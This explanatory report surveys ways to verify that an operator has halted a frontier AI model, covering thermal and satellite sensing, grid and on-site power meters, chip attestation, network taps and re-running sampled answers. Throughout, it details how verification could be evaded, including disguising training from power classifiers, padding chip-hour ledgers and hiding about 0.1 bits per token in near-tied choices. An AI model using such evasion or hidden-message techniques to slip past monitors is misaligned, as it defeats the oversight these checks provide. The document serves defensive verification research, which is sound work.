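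The group was campaigning against xAI's application for an air permit, and the company's claim had reached the public secondhand. A turbine also stays warm for some time after it stops, so some of the hot turbines may have been idle. But 18 of them would have had to be idle for the figure of 15 to be right at that moment, which is hard to believe. Unlike secret intelligence, the images were easy to use in public. A US senator later cited them in a complaint about xAI, according to the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities*.

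In a second case, xAI parked 27 turbines on trailers in Southaven, Mississippi, to power Colossus 2. In late January 2026 the news organization Floodlight flew a thermal drone there and found 15 turbines running without permits, as it reported in *'A different set of rules'*. The drone images distinguished running turbines from idle ones at the same plant, and this time nobody disputed that those 15 were on. State regulators said the turbines needed no permit because they were mobile, while a former federal enforcement chief called their operation illegal. xAI did not respond to Floodlight's questions.

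Verifying a halt would be harder than what either investigation did. A single flight can disprove a claim that only 15 turbines are on by finding a sixteenth that is hot, but confirming the claim would require finding all the others cold whenever anyone might have used them. The flights also took place in a country that allowed them. *How to Catch a GPU* points out that a state can close its airspace, and the states with the most to hide have the strongest reason to do so. Agreed overflights could solve that problem, but a rival would then know when to expect them.

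Satellites can also detect the exhaust. In *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) measured pollution from the Southaven plant with TEMPO, a NASA instrument that observes the United States hourly. Its pixels are 2 by 4.5 kilometers, and one hour's image is too noisy to isolate a single plant, so the team averaged two weeks of images at a time, rotating each to a common wind direction so that the plumes lined up. They then subtracted the pollution that Memphis produced before the turbines arrived.

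A plume first appeared in December 2025, although records that Floodlight obtained show that some turbines had been in use since at least November. Emissions then rose more slowly than the number of turbines, and Gauld and colleagues infer that xAI was running only part of the fleet. In this case, the evidence measures use as well as capacity. After February 2026 the plant emitted an average of 870 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour, and a two-week estimate has an error of roughly 220 kilograms an hour. A complete stop would show up within weeks, but halving emissions would be easy to miss because the drop would be only about twice the error.

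The method also worked only because the plant was dirty. Its emissions were about 19 times the level implied by the permit for its permanent turbines, which have pollution controls. Gauld and colleagues say they could not have detected emissions at the permitted level. So if the plume disappeared, it could mean that xAI had shut down the computers, installed better filters, or switched to grid power.

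### Electricity from the grid

Power companies know how much electricity each large customer uses, and their records are more direct evidence than heat or exhaust. Wasil and colleagues suggest estimating a data center's computing from the energy it receives. For verifying a halt, the most useful result is an upper limit. If one of M's sites fell from 100 megawatts to five, it could be running at most 2,500 chips at two kilowatts each. That would be too few for the old public service but enough for 312 copies of K3.1 Pro.

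The verifier first has to get the utility's records. *How to Catch a GPU* lists the utility's cooperation as a requirement, but a rival state may own the utility or be able to tell it what to report. Published totals for a whole region are harder to falsify but much less informative. In a region with 20,000 megawatts of demand, a 100-megawatt site accounts for half a percent, so a change in the weather could hide its shutdown.

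A magnetic sensor near the power line could measure a site's electricity use without relying on the utility. The magnetic field around a wire is proportional to the current in it, and commercial data firms have long used such sensors to estimate power plants' output for electricity traders. A site drawing 100 megawatts through a 230-kilovolt line needs about 250 amperes in each wire, so a complete shutdown would be obvious, but eight hidden chips would add only about 0.04 amperes. The sensor has to be close to the line, which in a rival's territory requires either permission or spying, and it gives a clear answer only if the line serves no other large customer. Buried cables are harder to measure because their wires lie close together and the magnetic fields largely cancel out.

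Even an accurate reading covers only power from the grid. Colossus 2 has its own gas plant about 1.5 kilometers away, so its grid use is weak evidence of how heavily its chips are being used. A site with both kinds of supply could switch from grid power to its own on the day of a halt.

Data centers can also leave the grid unexpectedly. In July 2024, a fault on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia led many of them to switch to backup power at nearly the same time. The grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of load, as much as 15 of M's sites would draw. In grid data alone, this would have looked like a huge shutdown, even though backup power is meant to keep the computers running.

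An operator could fake a shutdown by running the site on diesel generators, but not for long at full scale. At a typical 0.27 liters of diesel per kilowatt-hour, a 100-megawatt site would burn about 650,000 liters a day, or roughly 20 tanker trucks. The trucks and the hot exhaust stacks would show up in satellite images. A 16-kilowatt server running one copy of K3.1 Pro would need only about 100 liters a day, or about half an oil drum. A verifier who compares grid data with thermal images could catch a faked shutdown of the whole site much more easily than a single server left running on a small generator.

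### A fall in power does not identify the model

Suppose one of M's 100-megawatt sites uses 30 megawatts for M, 40 for training other models and 30 for ordinary cloud computing. The table shows how three choices by the operator would look from outside.

| What the operator does | Power drawn afterward | Is M running? |
|---|---|---|
| Stops M and leaves its chips idle | A little over 70 MW | No |
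| Keeps M and cuts training by 30 MW | A little over 70 MW | Yes |
| Stops M and gives its chips to a permitted model | About 100 MW | No |

The power stays a little above 70 megawatts in the first two cases because idle chips still use some electricity. A verifier who treats the fall in power as proof of a halt would accept the cheat in the second case and accuse the honest operator in the third. Better satellites would not solve this, because a chip gives off the same heat whichever model it runs. Meters on site could at least measure each row of servers separately.

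A promise to stop all AI work at the site would avoid this problem only if nothing else ran there. Scher and Thiergart think satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others, so the 30 megawatts of cloud computing would hide a lot of inference. Outside evidence is strongest when the operator has promised to cut the power to every chip. The fans should then stop, the building should warm and cool with the weather, and the current in the power line should fall almost to zero. All of this would be very difficult to fake for weeks at a 100-megawatt site. A single server could still run unnoticed, because it would use less electricity than the lights and security systems of a building that size.

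## Can an on-site power meter show that AI is no longer running?

An on-site meter can measure the power used by a single row of servers, or even a single chip, which satellites and grid data cannot. With enough meters, a verifier can show fairly convincingly that chips have gone idle. It is much harder to show that M has stopped while the same chips do other work. Researchers published the main experiments on this in 2026. Most tested ways to detect hidden training, and their headline accuracy figures do not apply to hidden use of a finished model.

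### Why computing shows up in the current

A chip computes by switching transistors on and off, which takes energy, so it draws more current when busy than when idle, in a pattern that depends on the work. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reports the power use of servers with four H100s each at a US national laboratory. A server used about 420 watts when idle and about 2,800 watts while answering a steady stream of prompts with the open model Llama-3 70B. If it stopped answering but stayed switched on, its power use would fall by about 85%.

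Vercellino and colleagues took the GPU figures from the chips' own power readings, which are accurate to about 5%. That is good enough for a laboratory studying its own machines, but an operator under inspection controls the software that passes those readings on. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, point out that an operator that wants to cheat could invent readings, or replay old ones from permitted work while the chip does something else. Better analysis would not help, because the readings would not reflect what the chip was doing.

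A verifier can avoid this problem by clamping its own meter around the supply cable. The operator can then mislead the verifier only by changing how much electricity the equipment actually uses. The verifier needs access to the building, seals against tampering and probably a continuing presence on site.

A meter on the cable can also pick up activity that the graphics chip doesn't report. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) compared one chip's power readings with those of an ordinary smart plug while a desktop computer ran 49 different jobs. During honest AI and scientific work, the rest of the computer used 68 to 80 watts on top of what the chip reported. During some attempts to disguise training, it used 180 to 230 watts, because the disguise kept the main processor busy.

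### Recognizing training

Most of Rahman and Tajdari's work used data reported by the chips themselves. They recorded nine readings a second, including power, temperature and memory use, during 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU. They built a classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples to sort recordings into categories. It distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, detecting 98.9% of training and wrongly flagging 3.1% of other work.

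They also spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier against them. The hardest disguises to detect assumed a cheater with full knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier. After retraining on other disguises, the classifier detected 43% to 87% of these, depending on the type. All of these figures assume that nobody has tampered with the readings.

Gargiulo and Kulp avoided that assumption by using a Rogowski coil, which loops around the power cable and measures changes in current. They made 930 five-second recordings on one Nvidia H200. The recordings covered 17 open models, each doing inference and three kinds of training. They also covered 25 non-AI jobs, including leaving the chip idle. The researchers' classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that weren't in its training data.

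They made another 680 recordings of training under four disguises and tested the classifier on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises but only 48% to 88% under the fourth, depending on the model. Adding a rule that detects the brief dip in power when a training program updates the weights raised that to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. The coil took ten million readings a second, but the classifier did almost as well with one reading in 256, so a cheaper instrument might be enough.

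Putting a coil on each of the 50,000 chips at one of M's sites would still be a big job. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests whether a single meter on the whole building's supply could detect a large training run. Chips that train a model together alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in step with them. The rate drifts, so the paper tracks it with a method adapted from sonar and gravitational-wave research.

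Kimpson and colleagues tested their method on simulated training and simulated ordinary work because they had no measurements from a real data center. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. The best disguise they tried hid the training in 73% of five-minute periods, but over a full day the method caught 87% of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In a small-scale test, this disguise nearly doubled the computing needed to train a model equally well. They also warn that energy storage between the chips and the meter could flatten the rhythm in the power readings.

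All three studies rely on features of training that inference lacks. To adjust a model's weights, a training program must work backward through the model after each forward pass, which roughly triples the energy per token, and then update the weights. In a large run, thousands of chips do this in step. A copy of M that is only answering questions does none of this. The classifiers would correctly label a secret copy of M as inference, which they treat as permitted, so the 98% and 97% figures don't measure how often they would detect a broken halt.

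Both classifiers can still separate AI work from other computing, and Gargiulo and Kulp's 97% includes telling inference from non-AI jobs. That would help if the operator had promised to stop all AI work at a site but could continue ordinary cloud computing. But the disguises in these studies were all for training. No one tried to make inference look like, say, video processing, so the 97% applies only to an operator that isn't hiding anything.

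None of the three studies tested whether M can be told apart from another model, which is a separate problem. It may be possible in principle, since Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier attacks that recovered a neural network's design from a chip's physical emissions.

### Flagging anything that isn't on the list

A verifier can instead record permitted work and investigate anything that differs from it, as Scher and Thiergart suggested. This suits a halt better because the verifier doesn't need to know in advance what a violation looks like. Kimpson (2026) tested the approach with a current coil in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*.

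Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of the current drawn by one H200 GPU running a small language model of 168 million parameters. The permitted work was reading prompts, writing answers and sitting idle. A program learned the current patterns of this work from one set of recordings, which included no examples of training. Kimpson used a second set of recordings of permitted work to set the threshold for how unusual a recording had to be before the program flagged it. An alarm started when the program flagged three out of five consecutive recordings.

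On the test day, Kimpson hid training bursts of five seconds to four minutes among periods of permitted inference. The monitor detected all 188 bursts that counted, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

The method depends heavily on the quality of the reference recordings. Kimpson distinguishes two ways in which bad ones can cause it to fail:

- **Loud failure.** The verifier forgets to record one kind of permitted work, and the monitor then raises alarms whenever the chip does it. With only answer-writing in the reference, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time that the chip was idle. This makes the monitor useless, but at least everyone can tell that something is wrong.
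- **Silent failure.** The monitor misses violations and raises no alarms on permitted work, so it appears to be working perfectly. This happened when Kimpson left idle recordings out of the first set but included them in the second. They looked strange to the program, which pushed the threshold so high that it missed all 188 bursts of training.

An operator could deliberately cause a silent failure by running forbidden work while the verifier makes the reference recordings. Adding just 18 recordings of training to the 340 that set the threshold was enough to hide one kind of disguised training completely.

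Kimpson therefore recommends testing the monitor with known violations. In the silent failure above, the monitor flagged only 0.17% of openly run training, so a single test would have exposed the problem. But the test has to resemble the violation the verifier is worried about. After the 18 recordings were added, the monitor still flagged more than 99% of openly run training but missed disguised training. To test a monitor meant to verify a halt, inspectors would have to run some inference, perhaps by briefly starting M itself while they watched.

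The closest evidence on hidden inference comes from the tests with incomplete references. When prompt-reading was missing from both sets, the monitor flagged every recording of it. When the reference contained only answer-writing, the monitor also flagged every recording of an idle chip. Answering and idling therefore look very different, so a monitor trained only on idling should flag a chip that starts answering. Kimpson didn't test this. It should be easier with an ordinary power meter, which would also show the power level rising, whereas the coil in the experiments could not register a steady current and the program did not use signal strength.

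Idling was less consistent than answering. The monitor flagged 0.1% of the idle recordings from one day and 9% of those from the next. References also go out of date. When Kimpson made them in a few minutes on a single day, the monitor flagged 29% of answer-writing on other days, so verifiers would need to record them over several days.

False alarms are another obstacle at full scale. The monitor raised one false alarm while a single chip idled for 8.35 hours. At that rate, a halted site with 50,000 chips would produce about 6,000 false alarms an hour. One alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, and inspectors could ignore brief alarms, but the true rate would have to be thousands of times lower to be manageable.

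Kimpson used a single model throughout, so the experiment doesn't show whether the monitor would detect a second model answering questions alongside one the site is still allowed to run.

### How much hidden computing could a power reading miss?

A verifier might estimate only how much computing took place, without identifying what it was for. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated the most hidden computing that an operator could do without using enough energy to raise suspicion, in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* They counted arithmetic operations of any kind, so their result applies as directly to hidden inference as to hidden training.

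Suppose the verifier watches one chip for a fixed period. The energy it uses, E, has three parts:

E = a × D + c × X + O

D is the number of operations the operator has declared, and a is the average energy each one takes. X is the number of hidden operations, and c is the average energy each of those takes. O is the overhead, the energy the chip uses whether or not it is computing. The verifier measures E and assumes that the declared operations ran, which it has to check in some other way.

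The verifier doesn't know a exactly, because the energy a calculation takes depends on the precision of the numbers, where the chip stores them and the chip's voltage. It also depends on the numbers' values, since multiplying by zero switches fewer transistors. The verifier knows only that a lies between a minimum a₁ and a maximum a₂, and that the overhead lies between O₁ and O₂. To avoid accusing an honest operator, it can raise the alarm only if E exceeds a₂ × D + O₂, the most energy an honest operator could have used.

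A cheating operator does the declared work at the lowest cost, a₁, and keeps the overhead down to O₁. It can then spend the energy it has saved on hidden operations, choosing the kind with the lowest c. Setting E to the alarm level and solving for X gives the most it can hide:

X = [(a₂ − a₁) × D + (O₂ − O₁)] ÷ c

This is easier to interpret as a share of what the chip can do. Let N be the most operations that the chip could perform in the period at the declared precision, and let u be D ÷ N, the share of capacity that the declared work takes up. Dividing both sides by N gives β, the hidden work as a share of capacity:

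β = u × (a₂ − a₁) ÷ c + (O₂ − O₁) ÷ (c × N)

The hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free. So β can't exceed g × (1 − u), where g is how many times faster the chip runs at the hidden work's precision than at the declared work's.

Kimpson and colleagues measured these quantities on Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020. Declared work at 16-bit precision took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. The cheapest hidden work, at 8-bit precision, took 0.51. Overhead ranged from 59.8 to 101 watts, a difference of 41.2. The chip's top speed is 312 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and twice that at 8 bits, so g is 2. With these values, the energy formula becomes

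β = 2.14 × u + 0.26

and the time limit is 2 × (1 − u). The first rises with u and the second falls. They meet when the declared work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity, and β is then 1.16.

In the worst case, the verifier can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's maximum output at the declared precision. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden 8-bit work would run twice as fast. A power reading this uncertain is close to useless for checking a limit on use.

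The figure of 1.16 may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that the operator can achieve the lowest energy use for declared work, the lowest overhead and the lowest energy use for hidden work all at once. To test how much a real cheat could hide, Kimpson and colleagues ran the same declared work twice. The honest run used data that take a lot of energy to process, while the cheating run used data that take less and used the difference for hidden work. The cheating run passed the verifier's test even when the hidden work reached 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The true worst case is therefore somewhere between 0.41 and 1.16.

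The team then calculated how far β would fall if the verifier knew more. The verifier could estimate a by rerunning the declared work on its own hardware, which would lower β to 0.34. If it could also assume that the hidden work was a real language model, β would fall to 0.071, because the two versions of a real model layer that the team tested took at least 2.53 picojoules. The 0.51 figure came from multiplying zeros, which does no useful work. If the chip was also known to be busy throughout, its overhead would vary less than if it might be cold, and β would fall to 0.059.

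That last figure depends on many conditions. Rerunning the work helps only if the verifier knows the clock speed of the operator's chip, because voltage varies with clock speed and changes the energy per operation. Nobody has a usable way to observe the clock speed from outside, and without it β stays at about 1. The team also trusted the chip's own energy readings. A real verifier would use an external meter, whose readings are less certain because they include power losses and cooling.

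### Why a full stop is easier to check than throttling

Kimpson and colleagues were concerned with chips that have permitted work to do, and they do not discuss halts. But their formula covers a halt too. If the operator has promised to stop everything, the declared work is zero, so u is zero and the first term disappears. All that is left is the uncertainty about overhead:

β = 41.2 watts ÷ (0.51 picojoules × 312 trillion per second) = 0.26

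The table makes the same substitution at each stage. The right-hand column is deduced from the formula, although the paper gives 0.040 as the overhead's share of its final result.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Worst case with some work permitted | Worst case after a full stop |
|---|---|---|
| Energy used and declared precision | 1.16 | 0.26 |
| Also the cost of the declared work, from rerunning it | 0.34 | 0.26 |
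| Also that hidden work is a real language model | 0.071 | 0.052 |
| Also that the chip has the overhead of a busy one | 0.059 | 0.040 |

With only the energy reading and the declared precision, a verifier checking for a full stop does more than four times better. The verifier also reaches 0.26 without rerunning anything or observing the clock, since there is no declared work whose energy use must be estimated. The advantage is smaller in the lower rows of the table because overhead makes up most of the remaining uncertainty. For a halt, 0.052 is a safer figure than 0.040, which probably shouldn't count because a halted chip isn't busy.

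The team estimates that voltage can change the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5 but could not test this. In the worst case, the 0.26 would become 0.39. However, generating answers requires constantly fetching weights from memory, which takes far more energy than the arithmetic in these experiments, so hidden inference would probably perform fewer operations with the same energy.

Switching the chips off also removes the overhead. Each chip should then draw zero watts, so the verifier doesn't have to decide whether a chip drawing 90 watts is idle or secretly running AI.

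Throttling is also harder to verify with a power meter if the operator has promised to limit the number of answers. When Vercellino and colleagues sent prompts to a server at a steady rate, its power leveled off near 2,800 watts at about 25 prompts a second. In a related test, output kept rising at much higher prompt rates. A busy server could therefore give many more answers than promised with hardly any change in power.

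### What could hide at a 100-megawatt site

The same contrast appears in a whole building. Suppose one of M's sites has a single good meter on its supply, with an error of 0.5% of the reading, about the noise level Kimpson and colleagues chose for their simulated meter. How many servers, each with eight B300s and drawing 16 kilowatts, could run M without their combined draw exceeding that error?

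When the site draws its full 100 megawatts, a meter error of 0.5% is 500 kilowatts, enough to run 31 servers. If every chip is idle, the site should draw about 12 megawatts, based on the ratio of idle to rated power in Vercellino and colleagues' servers. The error is then 60 kilowatts, enough to run three servers. If the chips are off and the rest of the building needs one megawatt, the error is five kilowatts, less than one server uses.

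But the meter's error is often a smaller problem than working out what the reading should be. Vercellino and colleagues simulated a year at a one-megawatt data center that answers prompts and is 60% busy on average. Its power averaged 0.53 megawatts, with a standard deviation of 0.15 megawatts as demand rose and fell. Scaled up a hundredfold, that is a typical swing of 15 megawatts. The operator's logs could explain much of the swing, but a verifier that didn't trust them might miss hundreds of running servers.

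The power draw of idle chips also varies, though far less. The A100's typical idle power differed by about 24 watts depending on what the chip had just been doing and what was in its memory. If 50,000 chips varied that much and the operator could choose their state, the uncertainty would be 1.2 megawatts.

| State of the site | Source of uncertainty | Size | Servers it could hide |
|---|---|---|---|
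| Running | Meter error | 500 kW | 31 |
| Running | Changes in demand | 15 MW | 937 |
| Chips idle | Meter error | 60 kW | 3 |
| Chips idle | Which idle state the chips are in | 1.2 MW | 74 |
| Chips off | Meter error | 5 kW | 0 |

Monitoring for long enough averages out random errors in the meter, but it doesn't correct a consistent error, such as reading 0.5% low. Even with the other chips off, changes in lighting and ventilation could hide a running 16-kilowatt server unless the meter measures only the power supplied to the servers.

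More meters would help a great deal. Installing one for every 20 of the site's 6,250 servers would take about 313 meters. Twenty idle servers should draw roughly 38 kilowatts in total, and a single server that started running M would add about 14 kilowatts, an increase of more than a third. The A100 figures suggest a difference of only about four kilowatts even if all 160 chips changed their idle state at once. If the chips stay idle during a halt, these meters could therefore reveal a single working server, as long as inspectors had traced every cable and found no other source of power.

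The same 313 meters would be much less useful at a site that was still allowed to operate, because a busy server could switch from a permitted model to M without changing the total power draw.

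## Can the chips themselves prove what they are not running?

A chip's own hardware might be able to identify the model it is running, which a power meter can't do, because the model's weights have to pass through the chip. Many AI chips already have security features that produce signed reports about their software, and cloud customers use these to check a rented machine before sending it private data. Those customers only need to know that the right program is running, whereas someone verifying a halt needs to know that M isn't running on that chip or any other.

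### How a chip reports its software

Engineers call the signed report an attestation. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes the parts that make it possible on NVIDIA's H100. A check works roughly like this:

1. At the factory, the maker burns a secret key into the chip. The chip signs messages with it, and anyone can check the signatures with a matching public key, but nobody should be able to read or copy the secret one.
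2. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware, the built-in software that controls it, carries the maker's signature. It also computes a hash of what it loads. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing any part of the file changes the code.
3. The verifier sends a random number. The chip puts the number and the hashes into a report and signs it. The number is new each time, so the operator can't reuse an old report.
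4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of approved software.

A standard report covers firmware and settings, so it would reveal nothing about M. For the report to cover models, the approved software would also have to hash the weights it loads. Baker and colleagues call the result a workload certificate, a signed statement that a particular model produced particular outputs from particular inputs. A limited open-source version already exists.

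The verifier would have to check the hashes against a list of permitted models, because a list of banned ones is easy to evade. Changing one of the trillions of numbers in a banned model would give the file a new hash but barely affect the model's behavior.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

An operator could produce a valid certificate that chip 7 ran a permitted translation model at noon. But chip 7 could still have run the prohibited model five minutes later, and chip 8 could have run it at noon. Verifying a halt requires proof that no chip ran the prohibited model at any time.

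Baker and colleagues suggest making the chips start only with software that records every job, so that the operator can't skip or delete a certificate. That software would have to recognize disguised weights, which is an unsolved problem. For instance, an operator might scramble M's weights and load them as data for a physics simulation.

Even complete records from chip 7 reveal nothing about chip 8, so the verifier also has to add up the time of all the chips. One of M's sites has 50,000 chips and a week has 168 hours, which makes 8.4 million chip-hours to explain. An invented week might look like this:

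| Declared use | Chip-hours | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training other models | 3,360,000 | Certificates, re-running parts of the training |
| Answering with permitted models | 2,520,000 | Certificates, re-running a sample of answers |
| Ordinary cloud computing | 1,680,000 | Certificates |
| Switched off | 756,000 | Power meters |
| Under repair | 42,000 | Inspection |
| Unexplained | 42,000 | None |
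| Total | 8,400,000 | |

The unexplained time is only 0.5% of the total, but it equals 250 chips working all week, enough to run 31 copies of K3.1 Pro. A careful cheat would leave no such gap and would overstate another entry instead. If the operator overstated the time spent on permitted answers by 5%, it could hide 126,000 chip-hours of other work, enough for 93 copies.

Padding makes declared jobs look slower than they should be, so Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier look for this slowdown. To do that, the verifier has to know how fast an honest operator would have done the work, which the researchers also list as an open problem.

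If the operator has promised to stop all AI work, the lines for training and permitted answers should be zero, but ordinary computing could still conceal some AI. Scher and colleagues would allow limits on the numerical precision of chips to separate AI from other work. AI usually runs at low precision, while much scientific computing needs high precision. Such a limit could therefore help enforce a halt of all AI, but it wouldn't separate M from a permitted model.

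The ledger also depends on a complete list of chips. If eight chips are missing from the list, they can run a copy of K3.1 Pro for 1,344 chip-hours a week and the totals will still balance.

### Checking where a chip is

Timing how long chips take to send signed answers to servers in known places could at least show whether the listed chips have stayed where they should be. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip whose answer arrives within two milliseconds of the server's request is at most 200 kilometers away. An operator can make a chip look farther away by delaying its answer, but can't make it look closer, because the signal can't travel faster than light. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

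This would be precise enough to detect chips smuggled to another continent. It would probably not detect an operator moving eight chips from a declared site to a warehouse 30 kilometers away, and it can't locate a chip that never responds.

### Network taps and sealed processors

Other proposals put monitoring equipment next to the AI chips, so that a verifier doesn't have to trust the chips' own security. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues design a gateway that would hash all traffic entering or leaving a data center and send only the hashes to the verifier. The operator would store the original data.

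The verifier can later pick a hash at random and demand the data behind it. The data go to a secure facility that checks whether they match the hash and whether the declared job produces them. Neither side has to trust a processor made by the other, because glass splitters on the fibers let each side watch what the other's equipment sends.

If k checks are random and a fraction p of the records is false, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of catching an operator that misreports 0.1% of its records, no matter how much traffic there is. A single copy of K3.1 Pro would use one of a site's 6,250 servers, or 0.016%. If it produced the same share of the records, 3,200 checks would have only a 40% chance of catching it, and the verifier would need about 20,000 checks to reach 96%.

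The gateway catches results as they leave, so it would miss hidden work whose results stay inside, such as M helping to improve another model on the same site. It doesn't limit secret incoming messages, so prompts for M could arrive inside ordinary requests. The design also assumes that inspectors have ruled out any other connection to the building. Adding taps inside the data center could record what servers send each other, and perhaps what individual chips do. Taps between servers might work well against a large training run, but K3.1 Pro fits in one server, so those taps would record little more than its prompts and answers.

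The most ambitious design, proposed in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), would seal AI chips, singly or in small groups, in tamper-proof boxes, each with a second processor. All data to and from the chips would pass through this "guarantee processor", which could sign statements about the chips' work and combine them with those from other boxes. If anyone tried to open a box, it would erase its signing key and could destroy the chips inside. Both sides could inspect the designs, and a box that went without a software update for, say, three months would stop working.

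With enough of these boxes, states could prove negative claims. Petrie and colleagues give the example that no model above a certain size has ever been trained on a given set of chips. The same approach should work for inference, since the guarantee processor would detect M's weights being loaded, but disguised weights would again be a problem.

A stronger option would be to encrypt M's weights whenever they leave a box, so that only other approved boxes can read them. The operator could then halt M by withdrawing the approvals, and stray copies would be useless. This works only if M has been inside such boxes since training.

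*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers adding the hardware to existing chips as well as building it into new ones. Nobody has built the full system, and Ansari notes that published work hasn't addressed how much it would slow the chips down.

### Re-running a sample of the answers

Taps and certificates leave the verifier with claims to check. For example, an operator that promises to roll back from M to an older or smaller model is claiming that its answers come from that model. The verifier can test this claim by running that model on the same prompts, on a machine it trusts. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty includes such re-runs.

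An honest re-run may not match the original output, for two reasons. Models usually choose their words partly at random. Computers also round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. With rounding to three significant digits after each step, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. The order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that sent one model the same input 1,000 times with the random choice turned off and got 80 different outputs.

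Their method removes the randomness by having the operator and the verifier use the same seed, a number that determines all the random choices. For each possible next token, the model produces a raw score, ℓ. The program adds random noise, g, multiplied by a setting called temperature, T, and picks the token with the highest total. The verifier repeats this for every position in the answer and calculates

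gap = (ℓ + T × g for the verifier's choice) − (ℓ + T × g for the operator's token)

If both picked the same token, the gap is zero. When two tokens are nearly tied, rounding differences occasionally change which one is picked and produce a small gap. A different model produces more gaps, and larger ones. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens. It can process the finished answer all at once, so checking an answer is often three to five times as fast as generating it.

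Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, generating about a million tokens in each of nine setups. Over 98% of tokens matched between honest runs. The method distinguished a model compressed to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly after 300 tokens, roughly the length of a long paragraph. Detecting compression of only the model's working memory was harder and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

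The experiments did not include replacing one model with another. A successor that has had further training, as K3.1 Pro has had since K3, would probably differ from the original more than a 4-bit copy does, so the method should be well suited to checking a rollback.

Differences in hardware weaken the method. When the honest runs came from a mix of A100s and H200s, it could no longer reliably detect the smallest changes to one of the models, though it still detected 4-bit compression. One honest program for running that model produced gaps about as large as those from compressed working memory. An agreement could avoid much of this problem by fixing the hardware and software in advance. When both are fixed, special programs can already make runs match exactly, and Cankaya and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek has released some that supposedly cause little slowdown.

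The operator might also try to pass M's answers off as the old model's. Some methods compare a model's internal calculations instead of its choice of tokens. An operator could fool those by writing the answer with M and then feeding it through the old model to produce the right calculations. Checking tokens against a seed prevents this, because the old model would have picked different tokens with the same seed.

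Any tolerance the verifier allows for rounding also lets the operator hide messages. According to Cankaya and colleagues, an operator could hide about 0.1 bits in each token of a permitted answer by choosing between tokens that are nearly tied. If all 50,000 chips at one of M's sites wrote 2,000 tokens a second, that would come to 10 megabits a second. At 17 bits per token, this could carry the full output of more than 300 hidden servers running at Openzeka's rates. This is a worst case, but secret answers from M take far fewer bits than a stolen copy of its weights.

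False alarms would also add to the verifier's work. Karvonen and colleagues report their results at a false-alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, the 20,000 checks needed to find one hidden copy would wrongly flag about 200 honest answers. The verifier would then have to re-run more text from each of those conversations.

The verifier also needs the old model's weights, the prompts and the seeds. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) points out that a customer of a closed model never has all of these, so a rival firm can't run this check from outside. The operator would have to bring them to a machine that both sides trust. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) suggests using simple code for such a machine, even if it is slow, and having independent teams run several copies.

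A zero-knowledge proof can show that a calculation is correct without revealing the model's weights, but producing one takes a lot of computation. Karvonen and colleagues cite an extrapolation from one system that proving a single 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days, plus 23 days of preparation. *FlashProve-Next* adds that such proofs usually cover a simplified version of the model, so an honest operator sometimes can't produce one.

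All of this can show that the old model wrote the declared answers, but not that M wrote nothing else, so the verifier still needs the ledger and the taps.

### What exists in late 2026

NVIDIA sells chips with attestation and offers free software, Fleet Intelligence, that uses it. Customers install the software on their own servers, where it lists their GPUs, alerts them to faults and checks the chips' integrity. It works out the chips' location from how long messages take to reach NVIDIA's servers, according to The Decoder. On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA said it would require cloud companies outside the US that rent out its GPUs to use Fleet Intelligence, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*.

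The software covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, a small part of the installed stock. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA shipped nearly four million in 2023 alone. The integrity check works only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, according to daily.dev, a site for programmers. Millions of older chips can still run a finished model. The software is also meant to catch smuggling, so an operator that kept its GPUs at the declared address could run M on them without breaking any of the software's rules.

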